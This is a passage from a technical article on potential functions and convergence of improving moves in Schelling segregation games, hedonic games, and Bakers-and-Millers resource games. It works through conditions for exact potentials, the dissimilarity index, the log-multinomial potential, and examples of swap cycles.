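A group move can lower P even when every member gains. Suppose two friends value each other at 4 and live apart, each on a site worth 3 to them. If they jump together to two adjacent empty sites worth nothing, each rises from 3 to 4, while P falls from 6 to 4. Each friend gains 4 from having the other as a neighbour, but P includes that 4 only once. A swap avoids this problem because it cannot change whether the two agents are neighbours. Massand and Simon believed that with symmetric weights there is always an allocation that no group of any size would want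 to rearrange, but could not prove it. Ishizuka showed that this is false with exchange costs by finding a market in which, for every allocation, some group of at most six agents wants to rearrange its houses.

Economists know a version of the result for hedonic games, in which agents sort themselves into groups and care only about who is in their own. Anna Bogomolnaia and Matthew Jackson showed in 2002 that if an agent's value for a group is the sum of its values for the other members, and every two agents value each other equally, some division into groups is stable, meaning that no agent wants to move to another group or to be alone. A hedonic game is the case in which the map consists of separate blocks, each with room for everyone and with all its locations adjacent. Elkind and colleagues call overlapping neighbourhoods the fundamental difference between Schelling games and hedonic games,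 but when values are additive and symmetric, the same proof works with or without overlap.

*On the implementation of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (2023) restates Takashi Ui's theorem that a game has an exact potential if and only if it has interaction potentials, and that the potential is their sum. An interaction potential is a function of the choices of one group of players, and it adds the same amount to each member's payoff. For agents on a map, J gives one such function for each pair of agents, and the site values give one for each agent.

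### Agents who feel more strongly than others

Now let agent i multiply its utility from neighbours by a positive personal factor c_i, leaving its site values alone. One agent may care five times as much about company as another. The gains no longer match P, but there is a weighted potential, with the site values divided by the factors as before:

P = (sum of J over neighbouring pairs) + (sum of v_i(x_i)/c_i over all agents).

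A swap between i and j changes P by i's gain divided by c_i plus j's gain divided by c_j, which is positive if both gain. Sequences of improving jumps and swaps therefore still end. This is not guaranteed for swaps with compensation, because they can lower P. For example, if an agent with factor 3 gains 3 from a swap and its partner with factor 1 loses 2, a payment between 2 and 3 leaves both better off, but P changes by 3/3 − 2/1 = −1.

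Personal factors can also make the values symmetric when two types value each other unequally, provided J(A, B) and J(B, A) have the same sign. Suppose J(A, A) = 2, J(A, B) = −1, J(B, A) = −3 and J(B, B) = 6. Dividing the values held by every A by 1 and those held by every B by 3 leaves 2 within each type and −1 between them, which is symmetric. In general, the factors are |J(A, B)| and |J(B, A)|, and the common cross-type value is 1 or −1. J(A, A) and J(B, B) can be anything, since each concerns only one type and stays symmetric after division.

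Rents make this condition easier to meet. If white agents in Zhang's model also disliked black neighbours directly, with each one lowering their utility by d, the cross-type values would be −(1 + d) for whites and −1 for blacks. A weighted potential exists because these values, though unequal, have the same sign.

If J(A, B) is zero and J(B, A) is not, no positive factors make them equal, but the moves still end. The As do not care about the Bs, so the sum over A–A pairs plus the As' site values rises with every improving move by an A and does not change when a B moves. The As can therefore move only finitely often. After their last move, the Bs have an exact potential of their own, so their moves end too. The argument extends to longer hierarchies in which each agent cares only about those above it. Massand and Simon prove that under such a hierarchy there is always an allocation of houses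 that no group wants to rearrange.

### Two agents who chase each other

Suppose J(A, B) = 1 and J(B, A) = −1, so A wants to live next to B and B wants to live away from A. The map has two separate edges, one joining locations 1 and 2 and the other joining 3 and 4. There is one agent of each type, and all site values are zero.

| | A | B | Mover's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | |
| B jumps to 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 to 0 |
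| A jumps to 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 to 1 |
| B jumps to 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 to 0 |
| A jumps to 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 |

The placement returns to its starting point after four improving jumps. As in the chase between the hill and the harbour, there is no equilibrium. The same chase continues for ever on any ring of four or more locations.

The loop also shows why no choice of factors helps. For any values of J, A gains 2J(A, B) on its two jumps and B gains −2J(B, A) on its own. If a weighted potential exists, these totals cancel once each is divided by its agent's factor, which requires

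c_A / c_B = J(A, B) / J(B, A).

Both factors are positive, so the two values must have the same sign.

Location values can end this chase. If location 3 is worth 2 more to B than any other, B stays there even with A next door, because its payoff of 2 − 1 = 1 is higher than the 0 it would get by living alone elsewhere.

### Three types

With three types, the two-type condition has to hold for each pair, and the three ratios also have to fit together. Since c_A/c_B, c_B/c_C and c_C/c_A multiply to 1, so must the corresponding ratios of J. That gives the condition

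J(A, B) × J(B, C) × J(C, A) = J(B, A) × J(C, B) × J(A, C).

Suppose type A cares about type B twice as much as B cares about A, and B cares about type C three times as much as C cares about B. Scaling each type's values by a positive factor can make them symmetric only if A cares about C six times as much as C cares about A. If all six values are non-zero, such factors exist when the two values in each pair have the same sign and the product of the values around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is the same in both directions. Every sequence of improving jumps and swaps then ends. With more than three types, the products must match around every loop.

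The condition can fail even when all agents like one another. Suppose A values B at 2 and C at 1, B values C at 2 and A at 1, and C values A at 2 and B at 1. The products are 8 and 1. With one agent of each type on the two separate edges, two agents are neighbours and the third is beside the empty location. If A and B are together, B leaves to join C, then C leaves B to join A, and then A leaves C to join B. Each jump raises the mover's utility from 1 to 2 and is the only improving move. After twelve jumps all three agents are back where they started, and the game has no equilibrium.

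*A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (Yamamoto, 2015) gives an example of the same cycle among radio transmitters that avoid one another. Three links, each a transmitter with its receiver, choose between two channels to minimise the interference they receive. Link 1 receives more interference from link 3 than from link 2, link 2 more from link 1 than from link 3, and link 3 more from link 2 than from link 1. The two products are again unequal. Whichever links share a channel, one of them can reduce its interference by switching, and the best responses return to their starting point after six switches.

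Massand and Simon's example of a market without a swap equilibrium has a loop of six. Agents 1 to 6 occupy two separate triangles, and each wants only to share a triangle with the agent numbered one lower, with agent 1 wanting agent 6. Multiplying the values the agents place on each other around the loop gives 1 in one direction and 0 in the other. If 1, 2 and 3 start in one triangle and 4, 5 and 6 in the other, agents 1 and 4 both gain by swapping, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 6. The two groups have then exchanged triangles, and three more swaps return everyone to where they started. Every other division of the six agents also leaves some pair who would gain by swapping.

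The moves may still end when the products differ, as long as nobody cares about places. Suppose A values B at 3 and C at 1, B values A at 3 and C at 2, and C values A at 2 and B at 1. The products are 12 and 3, but on the two separate edges the moves always end with A and B together, since each values the other most.

Location values can make the same three agents' moves cycle on another map. Let locations 1, 2 and 3 form a path and locations 4, 5 and 6 a separate triangle. A considers only locations 1 and 4, and values 1 at 1.5 more than 4. B considers only 3 and 5, and values 3 at 1.5 more than 5. C considers only 2 and 6 and values them equally. A starts at 1, B at 5 and C at 2.

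| Jump | Change from neighbours | Change in site value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A from 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| B from 5 to 3 | 3 to 2 | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| C from 2 to 6 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A from 4 to 1 | 1 to 0 | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| B from 3 to 5 | 0 to 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| C from 6 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 |

In each round, A joins B once, B joins C twice and C joins A twice, and each pair separates when the agent that was joined moves away. Over the round, each agent gains more from the neighbours it joins than it loses from those it leaves. Site values can then make every jump an improvement for the agent that jumps, as at the crossing.

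The same construction works whenever all six values are positive and the products differ. If J(A, B) × J(B, C) × J(C, A) is the larger product, there are whole numbers p, q and r with

p × J(A, B) > r × J(A, C), q × J(B, C) > p × J(B, A) and r × J(C, A) > q × J(C, B).

On a map that gives each agent enough stops of its own, A can join B p times, B can join C q times and C can join A r times in every round, and suitable site values make every jump improving. If the other product is larger, the agents chase each other in the opposite direction. So for three types that all like one another, the moves always end on every map and for every set of site values exactly when the two products are equal. The agents may still settle even when such a cycle exists. In the six-jump example, if B moves first and goes from 5 to 3, all three agents are on the path and none wants to leave.

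## Cities divided into separate blocks

An exact potential exists for a much wider range of preferences if the city consists of separate blocks. All residents of a block are neighbours of one another and of nobody else, so the map is a set of unconnected clusters with an edge between every two locations in the same block. Grauwin and colleagues call such neighbourhoods bounded, like census areas or school districts, and contrast them with continuous neighbourhoods, which consist of the locations nearest to each agent. Each block has H + 1 locations, so an agent has at most H neighbours. Two agents of the same type in one block always have the same number of neighbours of each type, which is not always true of two neighbouring agents of the same type on a grid.

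### Entering one at a time

Call the two types red and green. Let u_R(m, n) be the utility of a red agent with m red and n green neighbours, and u_G(m, n) that of a green agent with the same neighbours. All agents of a type share one utility function. Grauwin and colleagues proved that an exact potential for jumps exists if, for all m and n,

u_R(m, n) − u_R(m, n + 1) = u_G(m, n) − u_G(m + 1, n).

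In a block with m + 1 reds and n + 1 greens, the left side is what a red resident gains if a green one leaves, and the right side is what a green resident gains if a red one leaves. The two gains must be equal in every block, but they may change with the block's composition. The effect of reds on reds, and of greens on greens, can be anything.

Rearranging the condition gives

u_R(m, n) + u_G(m + 1, n) = u_G(m, n) + u_R(m, n + 1).

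If a red agent and then a green one enter a block that already has m reds and n greens, their utilities on arrival add up to the left side. If the green agent enters first, they add up to the right side. Now fill an empty block one agent at a time and add up every entrant's utility on arrival. Exchanging two consecutive entrants never alters the sum, and such exchanges can turn any order of entry into any other. The sum therefore depends only on how many reds and greens the block ends up with. For R reds and G greens, with the reds entering first, it is

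F(R, G) = u_R(0, 0) + … + u_R(R − 1, 0) + u_G(R, 0) + … + u_G(R, G − 1).

The potential P is the sum of F over all blocks. As in Rosenthal's congestion games, an agent who jumps can be treated as the last to arrive in both the old block and the new one, so a jump changes P by the agent's new utility minus the old one. In a swap, removing both partners from their blocks lowers P by their two old utilities, and placing each in the other's position raises P by their two new ones. P therefore changes by the sum of the partners' gains, so any mix of improving jumps and swaps eventually ends.

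A loop of four jumps shows why an exact potential needs the condition once a block has two vacancies. A red agent and a green agent, from two other blocks, enter a block with m reds and n greens. Then the red one goes home, and the green one follows. What they gain and lose at home cancels, and the rest of the total is

u_R(m, n) + u_G(m + 1, n) − u_R(m, n + 1) − u_G(m, n),

which is zero exactly when the condition holds.

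### From linear utility to the Duncan index

Linear utilities, u_R = a × m + b × n and u_G = b × m + d × n, meet the condition because both sides equal −b. F is then a for each red pair in the block, d for each green pair and b for each mixed pair, as in the potential of the previous section. Grauwin and colleagues also rewrite it to show the part that vacancies play:

P = constant + (b − (a + d)/2) × (mixed pairs) − (a/2) × (pairs of a red agent and a vacant location) − (d/2) × (pairs of a green agent and a vacant location).

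If a and d are positive, P is higher when agents live away from vacancies, so they tend to crowd together.

Schelling's rule with a threshold of 1/2 is far from linear. Let an agent's utility be 1 if at least half of its neighbours are of its own type, or if it has no neighbours, and 0 otherwise. For a red and a green agent who share a block, suppose the other residents are R reds and G greens. The green agent's presence makes the red one discontent only if R = G, and the red agent's presence makes the green one discontent in exactly the same case. The condition therefore holds. To find F, let the majority enter first. Each of its members is content on arrival, and each member of the minority is discontent on arrival, so F is the size of the majority, max(R, G). Since max(R, G) is half of R + G plus half of |R − G|, and the total number of agents is fixed,

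P = constant + ½ × (sum of |R − G| over all blocks).

This is a form of the dissimilarity index, a measure of segregation that Duncan and Duncan proposed in 1955. The index is half the sum over blocks of |R/N_R − G/N_G|, where N_R and N_G are the numbers of reds and greens in the whole city. It is 0 if every block has the same mixture as the city and 1 if no block is mixed. If there are N agents of each type, P equals a constant plus N times the index.

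Suppose one block has three reds and two greens, and another has two reds and three greens. A green agent in the first block is discontent because only one of its four neighbours is green. If it jumps to the second block, three of its five neighbours are green and it is content. The sum of the two majorities grows from 3 + 3 to 3 + 4, so P rises by 1, and the index rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Every improving jump under this rule raises the index by 1/N, although no agent wants more than an even mixture.

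Grauwin and colleagues point out that the condition can fail for any other threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1/3, and a red and a green agent share a block with one other red agent and two other greens. The green agent's departure would make the red agent content by raising its share of own-type neighbours from 1/4 to 1/3. The red agent's departure would raise the green agent's share from 1/2 to 2/3, but the green agent is content either way. The condition always holds if the threshold is instead a number of own-type neighbours, because agents of the other type then have no effect. If every agent wants at least k neighbours of its own type, Grauwin and colleagues get a potential of max(0, R − k) + max(0, G − k) for each block.

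### Full blocks and local amenities

In a block without vacancies, the number of own-type neighbours determines the number of other-type neighbours. Each type's utility can then be any function of the own-type number, and the condition holds because it no longer depends on the other type's number. Grauwin and colleagues treat this case as the limit of a city with very few vacancies. In a city with no vacancies, nobody can jump, but by the argument above every sequence of improving swaps ends.

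In American surveys, black respondents preferred integrated neighbourhoods and white respondents preferred all-white ones. Such tastes generally violate the condition when there are vacancies, because a white arrival pleases black residents while a black arrival displeases white ones. When the blocks are full, an exact potential exists even with these tastes.

Site values can be added to this potential, as to any exact potential. Grauwin and colleagues use values that depend on an agent's distance from local amenities such as schools, shops or the city centre, and that may differ between agents. They mention the economist Charles Tiebout, whose theory that people sort themselves by local public goods is the main rival to Schelling's. Each added amenity makes the maxima of the potential harder to find.

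A favourite location can also come second, as it did for agents who count neighbours. With a threshold of 1/2, give an agent M if it is content and 0 if it is not, minus its distance from the favourite, with M again greater than the greatest distance. Then

P = M × (sum of the majorities) − (sum of all agents' distances)

is an exact potential. These agents differ from those of Chauhan and colleagues in one respect: a discontent agent does not care how far it is below the threshold.

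### Neighbourhoods that overlap

With continuous neighbourhoods, an exact potential exists only for the linear utilities above, with or without a constant added for each type. Grauwin and colleagues prove this with three locations, A, B and C, where B and C are neighbours and A is far from both. Reds live at A and C, and B is empty.

1. The red at A jumps to B.
2. The red at C jumps to A.
3. The red now at B jumps to C.

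Reds again occupy A and C. The two agents have changed places, but a second round returns each to its starting place, so an exact potential requires the gains of one round to sum to zero. Each agent's utility at A cancels, leaving the value of one more red neighbour to an agent at B minus its value to an agent at C. These two values must therefore be equal. Because the agent at B may have no other red neighbours while the agent at C has five, the value of one more red neighbour must be the same however many there already are, so utility is linear in the number of reds. A loop of four moves by a red and a green agent gives the same result for the effect of each type on the other.

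Two red agents in the same block always have the same number of red neighbours. On a grid, two neighbouring red agents can have different numbers, so even with the same utility function, one can want another red neighbour while the other already has more than enough.

A potential function can exist for nonlinear utilities even when blocks overlap. Grauwin and colleagues divide a city into blocks in two ways, with the second set of blocks shifted by half a block's diagonal. An agent's utility is the sum of what it gets from its block in each division, and the potential is the sum of the two divisions' potentials. Agents can now be affected by people in neighboring blocks of the same division, but each block still affects all its members in the same way. Pairwise values on a graph have the same structure, with each edge as a block of two locations.

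The theorem applies only to exact potentials. Grauwin and colleagues note that the moves may still end without one. An important case is when agents' utility depends on the share of their own type within their block.

### The logarithm of the share

Suppose an agent's utility is the own-type share of all residents of its block, counting the agent itself. In a block with three reds and one green, the condition fails:

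| Resident | Share now | Share after one agent of the other type leaves | Gain in share | Gain in log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | log(4/3) |
| Green | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 | log(4/3) |

A departing green is worth three times as much to a red as a departing red is to the green. In logarithms the two gains are equal, and this is true in every block. The log share is the logarithm of the agent's own-type number minus the logarithm of the block's population. A departure by the other type leaves the own-type number alone and lowers the population equally for everyone. So the log share meets the 2012 condition, and entering one at a time gives its potential. The reds enter first, each with a share of 1, whose logarithm is 0. The greens then enter with shares 1/(R + 1), 2/(R + 2) and so on up to G/(R + G). The sum of the logarithms is

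F(R, G) = log(R! × G! / (R + G)!).

Alimi and colleagues arrived at this function from another direction and for any number of types. For a block with n residents, n_1 of type 1, n_2 of type 2 and so on, they take the logarithm of the multinomial coefficient

n! / (n_1! × n_2! × …),

which is the number of different patterns of types that the residents can form when they stand in a row. Their function Φ is the sum of these logarithms over all blocks. It is approximately the sum of each block's population times the Shannon entropy of its types, a measure of how mixed they are. For agents who want a high own-type share, Φ falls with every improving move, so the rising potential is P = −Φ.

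Their proof is a short cancellation. When an agent of type t leaves block x for block y, only the terms for these two blocks change. Let n_x and n_y be the two populations before the move and t_x and t_y the numbers of type t in them. All factorials of the other types cancel, which leaves

change in Φ = log((n_y + 1)/(t_y + 1)) − log(n_x/t_x).

The move changes the agent's share from t_x/n_x to (t_y + 1)/(n_y + 1), so Φ falls by exactly the increase in the log of that share.

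Suppose one block holds three reds and one green, and another holds one red and three greens. If the lone red moves to the first block, the share of reds in its block rises from 1/4 to 4/5.

| | First block | Second block | Product of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 red, 1 green: 4 patterns | 1 red, 3 green: 4 patterns | 16 |
| After | 4 red, 1 green: 5 patterns | 0 red, 3 green: 1 pattern | 5 |

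Φ falls by log(16/5), about 1.16 with natural logarithms, and P rises by the same amount. This equals the red agent's gain in log share, log(4/5) − log(1/4).

P is an exact potential for agents whose utility is the logarithm of their share. Because the logarithm rises exactly when the share does, P is also an ordinal potential for agents whose utility is the share itself. P also works with any threshold τ, because a move that raises an agent's share capped at τ also raises the uncapped share, and therefore P.

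Most Schelling games leave the agent itself out of the share, and P can be adapted to them. The utility of an agent with neighbours becomes the logarithm of its number of own-type neighbours minus the logarithm of its total number of neighbours, with zero own-type neighbours counted as ε, where 0 < ε < 1/H. An agent with no neighbours gets log ε. The condition still holds, because an arrival of the other type changes only the total number of neighbours, which is the same for both agents concerned. Every improving move raises this utility, so on separate blocks the jumps and swaps of share-maximising agents always end, whatever the threshold.

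### Places that add and places that multiply

Rents, distance or rules may keep some agents out of some blocks, and the permitted blocks can differ from agent to agent. Best-response moves still converge, because P rises with every improving move and the restrictions only remove some of the moves.

Best-response moves also converge if agents add site values to the log share, because the potential is then exact. This covers agents who judge a block by its own-type share times a positive personal rating of the block, since the logarithm of this product is the log share plus the log rating. P plus the sum of the agents' log ratings of their current blocks rises with every improving jump or swap. Such an agent would accept a block rated half as good if its own-type share were twice as high, whether 1/5 instead of 1/10 or 4/5 instead of 2/5.

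Adding site values to the share itself can make the moves cycle. Suppose two reds always live in block 1, two greens always live in block 2, and block 3 is otherwise empty. A red agent r and a green agent g move between the blocks, with r starting in block 1 and g in block 3. Agent r adds 0.2 to its share in block 1 and 0.8 in block 2, while g adds 0.8 in block 1 and 0.2 in block 2. Neither adds anything in block 3.

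| Jump | Mover's utility before | Mover's utility after |
|---|---|---|
| g from 3 to 1 | 1 | 1/4 + 0.8 = 1.05 |
| r from 1 to 3 | 3/4 + 0.2 = 0.95 | 1 |
| g from 1 to 2 | 1/3 + 0.8 ≈ 1.13 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| r from 3 to 2 | 1 | 1/4 + 0.8 = 1.05 |
| g from 2 to 3 | 3/4 + 0.2 = 0.95 | 1 |
| r from 2 to 1 | 1/3 + 0.8 ≈ 1.13 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

Both agents are back where they started. Sharing block 1 lowers r's utility by 1/4 and g's by only 1/12, and in block 2 the losses are reversed. Each agent therefore joins the other in the block where sharing lowers its utility less, and leaves the block where sharing lowers it more. If utility depended on the logarithm of the share, both agents would lose log(4/3) in either block, and no site values could produce such a cycle. The cycle depends on agents making moves that improve their utility but are not best responses. If g makes its best response at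 the start and goes straight to block 2, both agents have a utility of 1.2 and stay.

The same six jumps can occur in Chauhan and colleagues' model, where agents have favourite locations. Suppose τ is 1/3 and agents do not count themselves in their shares. One red and two greens always live in block 1, two reds and one green in block 2, and one of each in block 3. Agent r's favourite location is in block 1, with block 2 the next nearest, and g's is in block 2, with block 1 the next nearest. Agent r starts in block 1 and g in block 3. First, g moves to block 1 to be nearer its favourite, and is content there with two greens among its four neighbours. This lowers r's share from 1/3 to 1/4, so r moves to block 3, where it is content. Then g moves to its favourite in block 2, r moves there too and makes g discontent, g returns to block 3, and r returns to block 1. P fails here because a content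 agent may accept a lower share for a better location. Agents who have no threshold and use location only to break ties between equal shares never do this, and their moves always end.

### Bakers, millers and shared resources

The log-multinomial potential settled questions about two existing games. In the Bakers and Millers game, each baker wants many millers and few other bakers at its location, and each miller wants the opposite. At a location with B bakers and M millers, each baker gets M/B and each miller gets B/M. If everyone can go anywhere, all of them sharing one location is an equilibrium. Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik (2025), in *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations*, restricted each baker to a personal list of locations but let millers go anywhere. They proved that an equilibrium still exists by giving an algorithm that constructs one. The algorithm concentrates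 the bakers in as few locations as it can, adds the millers one by one at the best location for each, and then redistributes the bakers.

The last step used Rosenthal's potential. When the millers stay still, the bakers play a congestion game in which k bakers at a location with M millers get M/k each, so the location contributes M × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) to the potential. This function does not include what millers gain by moving, so it did not show whether the moves end when both millers and bakers can respond. Whether the whole game has a potential remained open.

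Alimi and colleagues settled the question by showing that every sequence of improving moves ends, even if millers have lists of permitted locations too. A baker's utility M/B equals 1/s − 1, where s is the bakers' share of the location, so bakers want a low own-type share, and so do millers. For such agents, Φ itself rises with every improving move. Suppose one location has five bakers and seven millers, and another has three of each. If a baker moves from the second location to the first, the baker's utility rises from 1 to 7/6 and Φ rises by log(13/12). If a miller instead moves from the first to the second, the miller's utility rises from 5/7 to 3/4 and Φ rises by log(49/48).

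Restrictions can still lead to poor outcomes. In an example by Krogmann and colleagues, there is one miller, and each baker can use either a common location or a private one. Everyone could meet at the common location, but it is also an equilibrium for each baker to stay at its private location while the miller serves only one of them.

In the other game, from *Strategic Resource Selection with Homophilic Agents* (Gadea Harder, Krogmann and colleagues, 2023), red and blue agents choose among the schools, pubs or other shared resources open to them. An agent's utility is the share of its resource's users who are of its own type, capped at τ. The paper proves that improving moves always end if τ is at most 1/2, and conjectures the same for all τ. Part of the proof uses the sum of the majorities over all resources, the same function that Grauwin and colleagues found for Schelling's rule. For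 any τ, an improving move never lowers this sum but may leave it unchanged. For moves that leave it unchanged, the paper sorts all agents' utilities from highest to lowest and shows that the first entry to change rises.

The sum of all agents' utilities is not a potential here. When a red agent leaves a block of five reds and three blues to join a block of one red and one blue, its share rises from 5/8 to 2/3 and P rises by log(16/15), but total utility falls from 5.25 to about 5.24. Gadea Harder and colleagues make the same point, but their example fails because the mover's share drops from 19/100 to 2/11. Alimi and colleagues used their potential to confirm the conjecture for every τ and to extend it to more than two types. They gave only a sketch, which the argument about capped shares completes.

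Gadea Harder and colleagues also consider "impact-blind" agents, who see a resource's current mixture but not its number of users, and so ignore the effect of their own arrival. Joining can only raise the own-type share at the destination, so any move that looks improving to such an agent is improving, and P covers these moves too. In this variant, total utility at τ = 1 is also an ordinal potential, whatever the actual threshold. When utility peaks at some mixture, as in *Stability in Single-Peaked Strategic Resource Selection Games* (2025), an impact-blind agent can end up worse off after moving, because its arrival can push the share past the peak. Such an agent may also gain from a lower own-type share in one move and a higher one in another, so neither Φ nor −Φ is a potential.

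Neither game includes site values, and its potential no longer guarantees convergence when they are added to the ratio or the share. At a location with B bakers and M millers, one more miller adds 1/B to each baker's utility, and one more baker adds 1/M to each miller's. The relative size of these effects varies between locations, so personal site values can make a baker and a miller repeat the six jumps of r and g in reverse order. These papers leave open whether an equilibrium still exists for all such site values. The proof also depends on the blocks being separate, because on a connected graph the agents whom a mover leaves or joins have other neighbours of their own, and the factorials no longer cancel.

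## Swapping places when the share of one's own type matters

On a connected map without vacancies, where agents can move only by swapping, the number of mixed pairs often serves as a simpler potential than the log-multinomial one. If all locations have the same number of neighbours, it falls with every improving swap, whatever the agents' threshold.

### Equal gains

Take a full map with two types on which every location has k neighbours. Agent x, of type A, lives at location u and has a neighbours of its own type. Agent y, of type B, lives at v and has b neighbours of its own type. Suppose first that u and v are not adjacent. The neighbours of v are b Bs and k − b As, so a swap takes x from a own-type neighbours to k − b. In the same way it takes y from b to k − a. Both shares change by

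(k − a − b)/k.

If u and v are adjacent, one of the As next to v is x itself, which leaves u in the swap. Agent x then gets k − 1 − b own-type neighbours and y gets k − 1 − a, so both shares change by

(k − 1 − a − b)/k.

Either both partners gain by the same amount, or neither gains. The swap affects only the same-type pairs that include one of the partners, and the total number of neighbouring pairs is fixed on a full map. The number of mixed pairs therefore falls by the sum of the two gains, counted in own-type neighbours. If x and y are not neighbours and each has one own-type neighbour out of four, the swap gives each of them three, and the number of mixed pairs around them falls from six to two.

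As on separate blocks, a threshold only removes some of the improving moves. Chauhan and colleagues used this argument to prove that swaps on a regular graph end for every τ, and Echzell and colleagues extended the result to any number of types. With three or more types, the two agents who swap may gain different amounts, but both gains are positive, and the number of mixed pairs still falls by their sum.

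Partners who are not neighbours gain equally even if the graph is not regular. Agent x's new share is one minus y's old share, because the As and Bs together make up all the neighbours of y's location v. Likewise, y's new share is one minus x's old share, so both shares change by one minus the sum of the old shares. If the partners are neighbours, each gains 1/d less, where d is the number of neighbours at the location it moves to. From this, *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games* derives a test for equilibrium when agents have no threshold. A placement with two types is a swap equilibrium exactly when the shares of every A and B add up to at least 1 if they are not neighbours, and to at least 1 − 1/d if they are, with d now the smaller of their two numbers of neighbours.

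In a regular graph, every node has the same number of neighbours, so an agent's share of same-type neighbours is proportional to the number of same-type pairs it belongs to. When nodes have different numbers of neighbours, equal gains in share can mean very different changes in the number of same-type neighbours.

### When locations have different numbers of neighbours

When two agents of different types who are not neighbours swap places on a full map, the change in the number of mixed pairs is each agent's own-type neighbours minus its other-type neighbours before the swap, summed over the two agents. Chauhan and colleagues give an example in which mixed pairs increase although both agents gain. Agent x has seven neighbours, five of its own type, and agent y has two neighbours, both of the other type. The swap raises x's share of own-type neighbours from 5/7 to 1 and y's from 0 to 2/7,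 and the number of mixed pairs changes by (5 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 1.

This cannot happen if τ is at most 1/2. Without location preferences, only discontent agents swap, and for such τ a discontent agent has fewer neighbours of its own type than of the other. Both terms in the sum are therefore negative, and the number of mixed pairs falls. Chauhan and colleagues used this to prove that swaps between two types end on every graph when τ is at most 1/2.

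Their proof omits the case where the partners are neighbours, for whom the change is larger by 2. Molitor's doctoral dissertation, *Strategic Residential Segregation*, covers this case. Each term is at most −1, so the change is at most zero, and it is zero only if each partner has exactly one fewer own-type neighbour than other-type neighbours. Each partner would then get exactly the share that the other had before, so they cannot both gain.

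If agents have no threshold, convergence depends on how much the numbers of neighbours vary. *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games* proves that swaps always end, for any number of types, if these numbers differ by at most one across the map, as they do on a path. Suppose there are two types, and the swapping agents, at u and v, are not neighbours. Let u have d neighbours and v have d + 1, and let a and b be the numbers of same-type neighbours that the agents at u and v have before the swap. If both agents gain, a/d + b/(d + 1) is less than 1, so a + b is at most d. The two agents together have 2d + 1 neighbours, so more than half of these are of the other type, and the swap reduces the number of mixed pairs.

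On a grid where interior locations have four neighbours, edge locations three and corners two, one kind of improving swap leaves the number of mixed pairs unchanged. A corner agent with no own-type neighbour swaps with an interior agent who has three out of four, and their shares rise from 0 to 1/4 and from 3/4 to 1. Before that corner can take part in another such swap, the type of agent at both neighbouring edge locations must change. Every improving swap at an edge location lowers the number of mixed pairs, so the swaps still end.

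On the eight-neighbour grid that Schelling used, corner locations have three neighbours and edge locations five, so an improving swap can increase the number of mixed pairs. For example, if a corner agent with no own-type neighbours swaps with a distant interior agent who has seven own-type neighbours out of eight, both gain 1/8 and mixed pairs rise by three. *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games* shows that improving swaps can cycle on this grid when agents have no threshold. Joining the opposite edges of the board makes the grid regular and rules out cycles. A threshold of 1/2 or less also rules them out.

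### Four swaps that repeat

Echzell and colleagues proved that 1/2 is the exact limit for arbitrary graphs. For every τ above 1/2, they built a map on which swaps between two types can cycle. For τ = 3/4, the map has 33 locations. Four of them form a row, and the other 29 are occupied by 16 As who are all neighbours of one another and 13 Bs who are likewise all neighbours of one another. For each of these 29 residents, at least 12/13 of neighbours are always of the same type, so the residents never move and only the people in the row swap. Besides its neighbours in the row, location 1 borders one resident A and one resident B, location 2 eight As and six Bs, location 3 two As and four Bs, and location 4 five As and two Bs.

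| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Share of the B who swaps | Share of the A who swaps | Change in mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B1 | A1 | B2 | A2 | | | |
| B1 and A2 swap | A2 | A1 | B2 | B1 | 1/3 to 3/8 | 5/8 to 2/3 | +1 |
| B1 and A1 swap | A2 | B1 | B2 | A1 | 3/8 to 7/16 | 9/16 to 5/8 | 0 |
| B2 and A2 swap | B2 | B1 | A2 | A1 | 5/8 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 3/8 | +1 |
| B1 and A2 swap | B2 | A2 | B1 | A1 | 7/16 to 1/2 | 3/8 to 1/2 | −2 |

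The types are now arranged as they were at the start, but B1 and B2 have traded places, and so have A1 and A2. Four more swaps return every agent to its original location. B1's cost, which is 3/4 minus its share, falls with each of its three swaps, from 5/12 to 3/8, then to 5/16, and then to 1/4.

The cycle is possible because location 1 has only three neighbours. When B1 replaces A1 at location 2, the share of own-type neighbours for the A at location 1 drops from 2/3 to 1/3, but whether an A or a B occupies location 1 changes shares at location 2 by only 1/16.

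The game is not weakly acyclic, because only one improving swap exists at every stage. At the start, the four shares are 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 5/8. B1 and A2 are not neighbours and their shares add up to 23/24, which is less than 1, so both gain by swapping. The other three pairs of an A and a B are neighbours, and all of them pass the equilibrium test.

The construction needs a bigger map as τ approaches 1/2, because the agents who move must be discontent with shares only slightly above 1/2. At τ = 0.51 it needs 801 locations. Agarwal and colleagues found a worse failure for agents with no threshold, a tree with no swap equilibrium. Locations on that tree differ by at most two in their number of neighbours, so the guarantee for differences of at most one does not extend to all maps with differences of up to two.

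### Three or more types

With a third type, even a low threshold no longer guarantees convergence on arbitrary graphs. Echzell and colleagues showed this for every τ with a second graph, on which the four agents start in the same order and make the same four swaps. At τ = 1/2, location 1 borders only location 2. Location 2 also borders eight Cs, four As and two Bs, location 3 borders four Cs and two Bs, and location 4 borders the same four Cs and three As.

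| | Share of the B who swaps | Share of the A who swaps |
|---|---|---|
| B1 and A2 swap | 0 to 1/8 | 3/8 to 1 |
| B1 and A1 swap | 1/8 to 3/16 | 5/16 to 3/8 |
| B2 and A2 swap | 3/8 to 1 | 0 to 1/8 |
| B1 and A2 swap | 3/16 to 1/4 | 1/8 to 1/4 |

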